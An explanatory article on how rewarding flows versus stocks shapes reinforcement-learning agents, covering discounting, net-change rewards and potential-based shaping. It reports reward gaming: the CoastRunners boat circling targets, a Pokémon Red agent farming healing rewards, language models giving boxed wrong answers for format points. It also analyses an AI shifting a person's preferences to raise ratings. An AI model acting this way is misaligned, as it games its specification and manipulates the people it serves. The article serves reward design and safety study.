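# Flow and stock objectives in reinforcement learning and AI agents

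## What it means to reward a flow or a stock

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer of the training has to decide what the reward measures. It may measure a flow, which is something that happens over a period, such as the units a factory makes in a day, or a stock, which is something that exists at a moment, such as the units in the warehouse at midnight. Accountants and economists have long separated the two, since a firm can do well on one and badly on the other. The distinction matters even more in reinforcement learning, because training shapes the program's behaviour to increase whatever the reward measures. A factory manager paid per unit probably wouldn't smash finished goods in order to make them again, but a program rewarded per unit might, unless its designers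 build in something to prevent it.

### Agent, reward and return

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, defines the basic terms. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a single number, called the reward, and a new state. A policy gives the probability of each available action in each state.

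One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the battery level (high or low), and its actions are searching, waiting and recharging. It gets a reward of +1 for every can and −3 each time its battery goes flat and someone has to rescue it. One policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. The reward calculation is part of the environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works, because the agent must not be able to change its task at will.

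The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the reward depends on how much is in store, the state must include that amount. If it depends on everything the agent has ever made, the state must also include a running count of that.

Some tasks break into episodes, runs with a beginning and an end, such as games of chess. Others, such as controlling a chemical plant, go on without limit. In both cases the agent's target is the return, which Sutton and Barto define, quite loosely, as "some specific function of the reward sequence". That looseness leaves the designer with two separate decisions. The reward function fixes what the agent gets at each step. The aggregation rule turns the whole sequence of payments into the one number to maximise. The simplest rule is a plain sum. In a task without an end a plain sum can grow to infinity, so the usual rule is a discounted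 sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by 0.9, and the one after that by 0.81.

A textbook exercise shows how much the aggregation rule alone can change an agent's incentives. A robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, and its return is the plain sum of these rewards. After training for a while, the robot is no better at escaping, because escaping on the tenth step and escaping on the ten-thousandth both return exactly 1. If the reward stays the same but is discounted at 0.9 per step, escaping on the tenth step returns 0.39 and escaping on the twentieth returns 0.14, so the robot has an incentive to escape sooner.

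Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, treat the aggregation rule as a design choice in its own right. They hold the rewards fixed and show, in a toy environment with three paths, that the ranking of the paths depends on whether the rewards are combined by sum, mean or maximum. The ranking can change because a run with a single reward of 5, for instance, has a higher mean and maximum than a run with rewards of 2, 2 and 2, but a lower sum.

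The same terms apply to language models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, the policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the whole response receives a single reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats the complete response as one action, so the episode is one step long. With one reward per episode, there is nothing to aggregate. The question of how to aggregate rewards returns when a model works as an agent over many steps and someone wants to reward it along the way.

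### The stock equation

Take any quantity that can pile up and run down: loaves on a shelf, money in an account, health points in a game. Write S(t) for the stock at the start of step t, P(t) for what comes in during the step (production), and L(t) for what goes out (loss). Then

S(t+1) = S(t) + P(t) − L(t)

Loss includes rot, sale, theft and deliberate demolition. A bakery that opens with 20 loaves, bakes 50 and sells 45 closes with 25. We can use these symbols to define five things a designer might reward.

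| Objective | What it counts | In symbols | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross flow | Additions during the step, ignoring losses | P(t) | A bricklayer's pay per brick laid |
| Net flow | The change in the stock during the step | P(t) − L(t) | How far a bank balance rose or fell this month |
| Level reward | The stock that now exists, counted afresh at every step | S(t+1) | Monthly interest on a savings balance |
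| Cumulative total | Everything added since the start, ignoring losses | P(0) + … + P(t) | The distance on a car's odometer |
| Final score | The stock or total at the end, and nothing before | S(T), or P(0) + … + P(T−1) | The weight of a pumpkin on judging day |

T is the number of steps in the episode. The level reward uses S(t+1), the stock after the action, because the reward for an action arrives with the new state.

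In the bakery example, the day's gross flow is 50, the net flow is 5, and a level reward is 25. If the shop then closes for a day with the loaves still on the shelf, both flows are zero, but the level reward is 25 again for the same bread. Like a stock, the cumulative total of loaves ever baked has a value at every moment, but losing loaves never lowers it.

Sutton and Barto's examples fall into different categories in this table. For a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical, they suggest rewarding the rate at which the chemical is produced, which is a gross flow. A walking robot gets a reward at each time step in proportion to its forward motion, which is a net flow if backward motion counts against it. A chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which is a final score. They warn against also rewarding the chess program for captures, since it might then find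 ways to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

The choice does not always matter. In another of their examples, an agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. The designer can give a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, which amounts to a level reward on a stock that is either 1 or 0. Or the designer can give −1 for every fall and discount future rewards, which penalizes the drop from 1 to 0. Either way, the best policy is to keep the pole up for as long as possible, because neither scheme rewards standing the pole up again.

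### Three readings of "maximise paperclips"

People rarely state a goal precisely enough to match it to a single row of the table. For example, writers have stated the best-known hypothetical goal in the literature on AI risk in at least three ways, each of which rewards something different.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". Manufacturing is production, so this goal is a gross flow, or a cumulative total if one counts over the machine's whole lifetime. The machine turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

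The second reading appears in an old version of LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer*. The entry credits Bostrom with the thought experiment but changes the goal, so that the machine maximises the number of paperclips "in its collection", which is a stock. The entry's list of things such a machine might do includes earning money to buy paperclips. Buying paperclips enlarges the collection just as making them does, but it would be worthless if the goal were to manufacture them. A later entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work, replaces the paperclips with molecular squiggles but keeps the phrase "in its collection".

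LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* currently defines the machine's utility function (its score for how good an outcome is) as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. This is a level reward added up over time. An earlier version in LessWrong's edit history described the function as linear "in the number of paperclips, or in paperclip-seconds", as if the two were interchangeable.

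They are not. Suppose one factory makes a single clip that lasts ten years, and another makes ten clips at once that all rust away after a year. Counting clips made, the second factory wins by ten to one. In clip-years they tie at ten each. If the size of the collection is what matters, the second factory is ahead for the first year and the first factory for the next nine, so the answer depends on when somebody counts. (The second reading is really a family of readings, since "in its collection" leaves the date open.)

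The thought experiment works under any of the three readings. It is meant to show that a very capable machine can have a goal that gives no weight to people, and such a machine would use up the Earth in each case. But a designer writing a reward for a real system has to specify which reading is intended.

### One slot, two policies

A small example lets us compare the objectives numerically. A single slot starts empty and holds at most one unit. At each step the agent may build a unit, dismantle the unit, or wait. Building in a full slot or dismantling in an empty one does nothing. Building and dismantling carry no penalty, a unit never decays by itself, and the agent can always build again. The discount factor is 0.9.

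Under the policy "build once and keep", the agent builds when the slot is empty and waits when it is full. Under "build, dismantle, repeat", it builds when the slot is empty and dismantles when it is full.

| Step t | Build once and keep | Stock afterwards | Build, dismantle, repeat | Stock afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | build | 1 | build | 1 |
| 1 | wait | 1 | dismantle | 0 |
| 2 | wait | 1 | build | 1 |
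| 3 | wait | 1 | dismantle | 0 |

P(t) is 1 on every step with a build and L(t) is 1 on every step with a dismantling. Everything else is zero.

When the return is a discounted sum and the reward depends only on the current stock and action, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, because an agent loses nothing by settling on one of the best actions in each state. Starting from an empty slot, such a policy has only three options: never build, build and keep, or build and dismantle forever. Never building earns zero under every objective in the earlier table, so whichever of the other two policies earns more is optimal, provided it earns more than zero.

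### What is optimal and what a system learns

An optimal policy is one whose expected return is at least as high as that of any other policy, from every state. With a single slot, you can work it out on paper. But Sutton and Barto say that in practice agents rarely learn an optimal policy. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that solving it exactly would take the fastest computers of the time thousands of years. For language models, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* measures a learned policy by its shortfall, the gap between its expected reward and the highest that any policy could achieve. Two policies with the same shortfall can behave quite differently.

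Sometimes a model falls short of the optimal policy by learning to earn only the easier part of the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a reward with one part for a correct answer and another for format, such as putting the final number in a box. The optimal policy earns both. But if the problems are too hard for the model, it can earn only the format points, and it learns to give confident, neatly boxed wrong answers.

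Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a more basic objection to inferring an agent's behaviour directly from its reward. Mathematicians have proved that certain learning algorithms converge on an optimal policy, but only under conditions such as very thorough exploration. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so the theorems do not carry over to real training. On this account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin becomes more inclined to put trash in bins, but it does not necessarily come to care about reward.

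The objection is good, but it weakens the study of incentives less than one might expect. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner grants that language models often game their specifications, finding unintended ways to score well, but argues that this differs from pursuing reward for its own sake. The gaming is what matters for flows and stocks, because an agent with no interest in reward may still dismantle units to rebuild them if training strengthened that habit.

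However, training can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen judges that many current models probably did not learn certain exploits that the reward would have favoured, because they never happened to try them in training. Similarly, in the slot example, even where "build, dismantle, repeat" earns the most reward, an agent that never dismantles a unit will not learn that cycle.

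It is also hard to infer a system's objective from good behaviour. Mallen argues that quite different motivations can earn the same maximal reward in training. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a system that optimises the return on a single action and one that optimises reward over the whole episode would behave alike in typical situations and differently only in unusual ones.

Working out an incentive on paper therefore predicts which behaviour training would reinforce if the agent came across it. To find out whether a given system has learned that behaviour, researchers have to train the system and watch what it does, including in situations where the rival objectives would reward different actions.

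## Rewarding gross output

Under a gross-flow reward, the agent in the slot example earns 1 for each build and loses nothing when a unit disappears. Under "build once and keep", it earns 1 on the first step and nothing ever again, so its return is 1. Under "build, dismantle, repeat", it earns 1 on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. With γ at 0.9, the return is

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26

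So undoing the work and redoing it earns more than five times as much as leaving it alone. Dismantling earns nothing, but it clears the slot, and under this reward an empty slot is worth more than a full one. An agent facing an empty slot can expect a return of 5.26. An agent facing a full slot has to spend a step dismantling first, so it can expect only 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74.

The loop earns the higher return at any discount factor above zero. Rebuilding is worth more when the agent gives more weight to the future, so the loop returns 1.33 at γ = 0.5 and about 50 at γ = 0.99.

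Deducting the cost of materials from the reward for each build doesn't make keeping the unit the better policy. A deduction of 0.3 leaves 0.7 per build and shrinks both returns in proportion, to 3.68 for the loop and 0.7 for keeping the unit. The loop stays ahead until the deduction cancels the whole reward for building. A penalty for dismantling does work, but it has to be large. With a penalty of c, the loop returns (1 − γc)/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1, the return from keeping the unit, whenever c is less than γ. A penalty of 0.5 still leaves the loop at 2.89. Keeping the unit becomes the better policy only when the penalty exceeds 0.9, nearly the full reward for a build.

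### No reward for making things last

The durability incentive is how much more an agent earns by making what it produces last longer. Under a gross-flow reward with unlimited storage, this incentive is zero, because the agent receives the whole reward for a unit when it makes it, and nothing that happens to the unit later changes the return. If sturdy units take even slightly more time or effort than flimsy ones, the agent does better by making flimsy ones.

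When storage is limited, the incentive turns negative, because a unit that lasts takes up space the next one needs. If the slot has no dismantling action and each unit falls apart by itself in time for the agent to build again every n steps, the return is 1/(1 − γⁿ).

| Steps from one build to the next | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 5.26 |
| 5 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| The unit never wears out | 1.00 |

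The agent's return is highest when a unit lasts only one step, and it falls by 4.74 when the unit lasts two. If we restore the agent's dismantling action, it can always get a return of 5.26 by demolishing whatever it has built. It then has no reason to prefer a unit that lasts two steps to one that lasts a hundred, but the sturdier unit doesn't survive any longer because the agent takes it apart.

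### Early cases

Researchers ran into this loop long before it became a concern in language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help it learn, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, earning reward during the half of each lap when it approached the goal, even though it made no net progress over the lap.

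Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short row of states. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. A step right therefore earns 2 in total, so an agent that steps right and then left gains 1 and ends up where it started. Without discounting, 200 steps back and forth earn as much as the reward for reaching the goal, and the agent can keep going.

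That calculation assumes an optimal policy, and a real learner might never find the loop. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested this in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, using a learning agent in a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned a bonus of 1. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 independent runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the bonus got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had discovered that it could collect the bonus by moving in a cycle. Getting worse with training is a useful warning sign that the reward may be wrong, as it was here, even when learning is working properly.

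Harutyunyan and colleagues also describe a case where a cycle does less damage. In the cart-and-pole task, they gave a bonus for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The goal is to keep going for as long as possible, so an agent stuck in a rewarding cycle may be doing roughly what the designer wanted. The bonus still distorts the task slightly, because a policy that holds the pole perfectly upright never earns it and so is no longer optimal.

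Another agent from the 1990s was learning to play soccer. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in the game, and it learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. This is very close to the slot example, because contact with the ball is a stock that is either 1 or 0, and the agent has to break contact before it can earn another reward for making contact.

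Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that did not equal the difference between a score for the new state and a score for the old one. The standard fix, known as potential-based shaping, is to give bonuses that equal this difference.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the most famous case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People playing the game try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared.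 Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) later described the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that a designer adds to make a task easier to learn. OpenAI, though, described them as the game's score. The difference matters for avoiding the problem, because a designer can end up with a gross-flow reward just by adopting a score that somebody else designed for people.

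The boat also differs from the slot in one respect. The agent in the slot has to dismantle its own work, whereas the game puts the boat's targets back up for free. A penalty for demolition would therefore have changed nothing. Paying for each target only once per race would have closed the loop, and so would subtracting points whenever a target reappeared. (A similar weakness affects language models that receive a score for each reasoning step, since a model can raise its total by repeating steps.)

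### Healing in Pokémon Red

The early cases are mostly anecdotes. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) measured one much better by training agents with and without the faulty reward and counting what each did. In the 1996 game, the player leads a party of up to six creatures through battles and mazes. Each creature has a stock of hit points, or HP, that falls when it takes damage. Potions and visits to a Pokémon Center restore it. The researchers studied roughly the first fifth of the story, up to the tasks in the town of Cerulean City.

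The agent's reward was the sum of four parts. It got 2 for each completed event, such as winning an important battle, and 0.005 for each map square it visited for the first time in an episode. A third part depended on its creatures' experience levels, at a rate that dropped to a quarter once the levels added up to more than 22. The fourth part was for healing:

R(heal) = 2.5 × Σ (HP after − HP before) / HP maximum

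The sum runs over the creatures in the party. The agent received this reward only when HP went up, and it received no penalty when HP fell. If a creature lost half its health and then recovered it, the agent gained 1.25 for no net change in health. Bringing one creature back from nearly zero to full health earned almost 2.5, which is more than the reward for an event and as much as the reward for 500 new squares.

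The exploration reward is also a gross flow, but the agent can collect it only once per square, so walking back and forth earns nothing. Taking damage, however, makes the healing reward available again. The exploration reward can still cause a different problem. When the researchers multiplied it by ten, the agent beat Brock, the game's first major opponent, in only 4% of runs. That agent was neglecting one part of the game in favour of another, but it wasn't undoing anything.

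In most of the experiments the agent started with a creature called Squirtle. When it started with Bulbasaur instead, it found a loop. Bulbasaur's move Leech Seed drains an opponent's health and restores its own. Zubats, wild bats that live in the caves of Mt. Moon, have a similar move called Leech Life. When the two fight, each keeps draining the other and recovering, so the battle goes on almost endlessly. The agent collected healing rewards throughout, because the Zubat kept removing the health that Bulbasaur restored. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center, which earned it another healing reward.

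With the healing reward, the Bulbasaur agent healed about 399 times per run and never reached Cerulean City. Without it, the agent healed about 9 times and reached the city in 26% of runs. Skilled human players averaged 23 heals over 30 playthroughs, and all of them reached the city. The agent therefore healed about 17 times as often as the human players with the reward, and less than half as often without it.

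These numbers are averages over five training runs that differed only in their random seeds, each measured over 30 episodes at the point in training where the agents completed the most milestones. The standard deviation is 177 on the 399 heals and about 5 on the 9, so there is little doubt about the difference in healing. The 26% is less certain, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The zero is more reliable, because the agent with the healing reward never got to the city, even at its best point in training. It was competent enough to reach Mt. Moon in 94% of runs, almost exactly as often as the agent without the reward, but then it stayed there to fight bats.

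The Bulbasaur results, on their own, clearly favor deleting the healing reward, but the results from the other starting conditions weaken the case. Each cell in the table below gives the result with the reward and then without it. Misty is the main opponent in Cerulean City.

| Starting condition | Heals per run | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 13 → 1 | 85% → 91% | 27% → 7% |
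| Squirtle, with fast text and no battle animations | 48 → 3 | 93% → 73% | 33% → 12% |
| Charmander | 26 → 3 | 53% → 88% | 2% → 0% |
| Agent picks its own creature | 34 → 6 | 75% → 45% | 29% → 1% |
| Bulbasaur | 399 → 9 | 0% → 26% | 0% → 0% |

Pleines and colleagues conclude that removing the healing reward generally hurts performance. The results for reaching the city look more mixed. Three conditions improved without the reward and two got worse, and with five seeds each, the six-point gain for the standard Squirtle agent could easily be noise. The pattern is clearer later in the game. No agent without the reward beat Misty more often than its counterpart with it, and none completed the other main task in the city, which some agents with the reward completed in 11% to 19% of runs.

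The healing reward was a bad measure of progress, but they explain that it had the useful side effect of getting agents to visit Pokémon Centers. When every creature in the party faints, the game sends the player back to the last Center they visited, or to their home in the first town if they have never visited one. Agents without the reward almost never went to a Center. They lost their whole party about nine times per run, and each time they had to walk back from the first town.

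The Charmander result also shows that luck affects whether an agent finds a loop. In at least one of the five Charmander runs, the agent settled near its home town, fought wild creatures there and went to the player's mother for free healing. Runs like that lowered the average, so Charmander agents beat Brock only 69% of the time with the reward, compared with 94% without it. All five runs used the same reward and algorithm, so whether an agent got stuck depended on what it happened to try. A designer who trained only one agent and saw it play well could easily have missed the problem.

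### Changing the source of the flow

In all of these cases, the agent repeatedly collects the same reward from an unchanged source. An agent can also increase a flow by changing its source. This matters most when the flow is a person's satisfaction, because the agent would then be changing the person.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a formal model of this. At each step t, the person has a cognitive state θₜ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and moods, and which determines how they rate what the AI does. The AI's actions can change that state. One natural objective is to add up the ratings as the person gives them at the time:

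R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise something close to it, because the reward at each step is usually engagement, such as clicks, from the user as they are at that moment.

In one of their examples, the AI can either do nothing or influence the person. Influence puts the person in an altered state for the next step, and doing nothing returns them to their original state. In the original state, the person rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. In the altered state, they rate doing nothing at 25 and influence at 20. The person therefore prefers that the AI do nothing in both states, by the same margin of 5.

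Suppose the interaction lasts five steps. An AI that never influences the person collects 5 at each step, for a total of 25. An AI that influences the person on the first four steps but not the fifth collects 0, then 20 three times, then 25, for a total of 85. We can also compare the scores each version of the person would give the two policies if that version rated all five steps.

| Who rates the five steps | Never influence | Influence four times, then stop |
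|---|---|---|
| The original person | 25 | 5 |
| The altered person | 125 | 105 |
| Whoever the person is at each step | 25 | 85 |

The first policy scores higher under each version, but the second scores much higher under the real-time sum. Influencing the person lowers the current step's reward by 5 and raises the next rating by 20, whatever the AI does next. To maximize this sum, the AI should therefore influence the person at every step except the last, when there is no next rating to raise. Only extreme discounting would change this. The later gain is still worth 18 at γ = 0.9, and it falls below 5 only when γ is under 0.25.

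The result depends on comparing ratings between the two versions of the person. If we subtract 20 from both of the altered person's ratings, they become 5 and 0. This leaves the altered person's preferences unchanged but removes the incentive to influence the person. So the whole incentive comes from assuming that a 25 from the altered person represents five times as much satisfaction as a 5 from the original.

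Someone could accept that assumption and argue that the AI is right to intervene, since the person ends up more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues reply that the two versions already agree about what they want, and that an AI should respect their judgement. I think the strength of this reply depends on where the numbers come from.

If they are answers to a request to rate the AI's actions, a person who has merely become a more generous rater is no better off. If they measured how happy the person was, the case for intervening would be stronger, though intervening would still override what both versions of the person want.

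In another of the paper's examples, the two versions give different results. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and rates the first attempt to show him some at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the interaction lasts more than two steps, the real-time sum favours converting him. A theorem in the paper generalises this to a class of simple settings in which the outcome of each action is certain and a changed person never changes back. If the AI can earn a higher average rating per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original, changing them is optimal over a long enough interaction. This is because the loss from changing them occurs only once, while the higher ratings continue.

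Making the AI look less far ahead removes that incentive but can leave others in place. Clickbait, for example, gets a good rating immediately and only later leaves users disillusioned, so a system that considers one step at a time will choose it. Designers could instead score everything by the person's original preferences. In the example with ratings of 5 and 25, this leads the AI to leave the person alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, it gives the AI an incentive to keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing.

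All of this concerns what would be optimal, and they built the small examples to make the point. They acknowledge that it is still an open empirical question whether recommender systems in use have learned to change people's preferences in harmful ways over long periods.

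## Rewarding net change

One way to repair a gross-flow reward is to charge the agent for losses at the same rate as it earns from additions. The reward at step t is then the net flow, S(t+1) − S(t). In the slot example, the agent gets 1 for building, −1 for dismantling and nothing for waiting. Without discounting, the rewards over T steps add up to

[S(1) − S(0)] + [S(2) − S(1)] + … + [S(T) − S(T−1)] = S(T) − S(0)

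Every stock between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this telescoping. The total depends only on the stock at the start and at the end, so a loop that brings the stock back to where it started earns nothing. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle would have gained nothing by circling if they had also charged it for driving away from the goal. In Pokémon Red, charging for lost health at the same rate as the healing reward would have taken the profit out of Bulbasaur's endless fights with Zubats. (Delta, a technique for training language models on step scores, relies on the same cancellation.)

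However, the undiscounted total gives the agent no reason to avoid the loop either. Over 101 steps, an agent that builds once and waits ends with a full slot and a total of 1. An agent that builds and dismantles 50 times and then builds once more ends with the same result, even though its slot was empty about half the time.

### Discounted change and discounted holdings

Discounting makes the timing matter. We can split the discounted sum of net changes into two parts, one for the new stocks and one for the old:

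[S(1) + γS(2) + γ²S(3) + …] − [S(0) + γS(1) + γ²S(2) + …]

The first bracket is 1/γ times the sum of γᵗS(t) from t = 1 onwards. The second bracket is S(0) plus that same sum. Subtracting gives

Σ(t ≥ 0) γᵗ [S(t+1) − S(t)] = −S(0) + ((1 − γ)/γ) × Σ(t ≥ 1) γᵗ S(t)

This holds unless the stock grows so fast that the discounted sums become infinite. The agent can't change S(0), and (1 − γ)/γ is positive, so discounted net change and discounted holdings rank all policies in the same order. A reward for changes in the stock therefore gives the agent an incentive to have the stock, even though the reward looks like a flow.

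In the slot example at γ = 0.9, the policy "build once and keep" has a stock of 1 from step 1 on. Its discounted holdings total 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a return of 1. Under "build, dismantle, repeat", the slot is full only at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The discounted holdings are about 4.74 and the return is about 0.53, so keeping the unit is now the better policy.

The loop still yields a positive return because each dismantling comes one step after a build, so discounting shrinks the penalty from 1 to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is in effect a reward for holding the unit for one step. But an agent with a full slot would lose by starting the loop, since it would take a penalty of 1 now for a later reward worth only 0.9.

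By the same calculation, the agent earns 1 − γⁿ for a unit that it builds now and loses n steps later. This amount grows with n, so the agent has an incentive to build units that last longer.

| Steps before the unit is lost | Net-change return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| Never | 1.00 |

Discounted net change also equals −S(0) plus (1 − γ) times the return from the level reward, which is S(t+1) at every step. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per unit of net change therefore creates the same incentives as a reward of 0.01 per step for every unit held. A net-change reward thus gives the agent a much weaker incentive to hold stock than a level reward with the same coefficient, which matters when a designer combines several rewards. Any drawback of rewarding holdings, such as an incentive to hoard, also applies to rewarding net change.

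### Potential-based shaping

Often a designer doesn't care about the stock itself and only wants to give the agent hints while it learns some other task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a small change to the net-flow formula makes such hints harmless. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus on top of the task's own reward:

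F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

According to their theorem, every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa. We can prove this by telescoping. Over N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺ × (final potential) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal.

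To check this in the slot example, let the potential be the stock. Building then gives a reward of 0.9, waiting with a full slot gives −0.1, and dismantling gives −1. Under "build once and keep", the agent gets 0.9 for the build and −0.1 at every later step, and those later rewards have a discounted total of −0.9. Under the loop, the agent gets 0.9 for each build and −1 one step later, which is −0.9 when discounted to the time of the build. Both policies have a total discounted reward of exactly zero, as does never building.

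This bonus differs from a net-flow reward only in the γ that multiplies the new potential. Subtracting the bonus from the net-flow reward leaves (1 − γ)S(t+1), a small reward for the level of the stock. The bonus does not change which policy is best, so the level reward is the reason keeping the unit was better than the loop.

In Klassen's row of states, where the task has a goal, a bonus of 3 for stepping right let the agent gain 1 on every trip right and back. Potentials that rise by 3 from each state to the next fix this, because stepping left then subtracts 3 and the agent loses 2 on the same trip. A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from a state. For a grid where every step subtracts 1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps remaining.

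Conversely, they proved that for any bonus not of this form, there is some environment where adding it makes a worse policy look optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this by showing that potential-based bonuses remain the only safe ones even when the designer knows certain things about how the environment responds to actions.

The converse doesn't imply that every other bonus is harmful in every task. If the slot had no dismantling action and its units never wore out, adding a building bonus to a level reward would be harmless, because the agent could only collect the bonus once. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer who knows the environment well can therefore use other bonuses, but a potential is safer when the environment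 might contain an action nobody thought of.

### Episodes that end, and training that ends

The proof relied on the final potential shrinking to zero, which doesn't happen in an episode with a fixed end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where this changes the best policy. The agent chooses between one goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With the bonus, the first goal earns 100 + 10γ and the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent does better by going to the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

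Similarly, if the episode in the slot example stops after ten steps, the leftover term gives the agent 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for ending with a full slot and nothing for ending with an empty one. The hint was supposed to be neutral, but it now rewards the agent for the slot's final state.

Grześ sets the potential of the last state to zero, so the last step cancels whatever potential the agent had built up. Skipping the bonus on the last step doesn't work, because the leftover term then depends on the state just before the end. Grześ's rule also applies when a designer cuts off training runs after a fixed number of steps. This case is easy to miss because the state at the cut-off may be an ordinary one that can keep its usual potential in other runs. A non-zero final potential is harmless if all policies end in the same state at γ = 1, as in Klassen's row, where the goal has a potential of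 9.

The theorem also does not cover how long the agent takes to find an optimal policy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate called a Q-value of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one without the bonus whose Q-values all started higher by Φ(s). For a Q-learner, the potential therefore acts as a set of initial guesses about how good each state is. If these guesses are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

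Reward shaping can fail even with a perfect potential if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a 25 × 25 grid, using the true optimal return from each state as the potential. Every optimal action then earned exactly zero, and every other action earned less. When they started all Q-values at 1 or at −1, the agent still hadn't converged after 100,000 steps.

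If the agent's value estimates start at 1, every action looks disappointing once tried, so the agent has to try them all. A mediocre action looks better than the untried ones when the estimates start at −1, and the agent keeps repeating it. Training converged quickly when they started at zero, but the agent's performance took much longer to settle. Shifting the starting value by just 0.01 solved that problem.

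The discount factor in the bonus can also give the agent a small penalty for an improvement. If the agent raises the potential from 100 to 101 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. Later bonuses make up for this in the full return, but an agent early in training hasn't yet learned to expect them.

### Direct and potential-based rewards on a simulated robot

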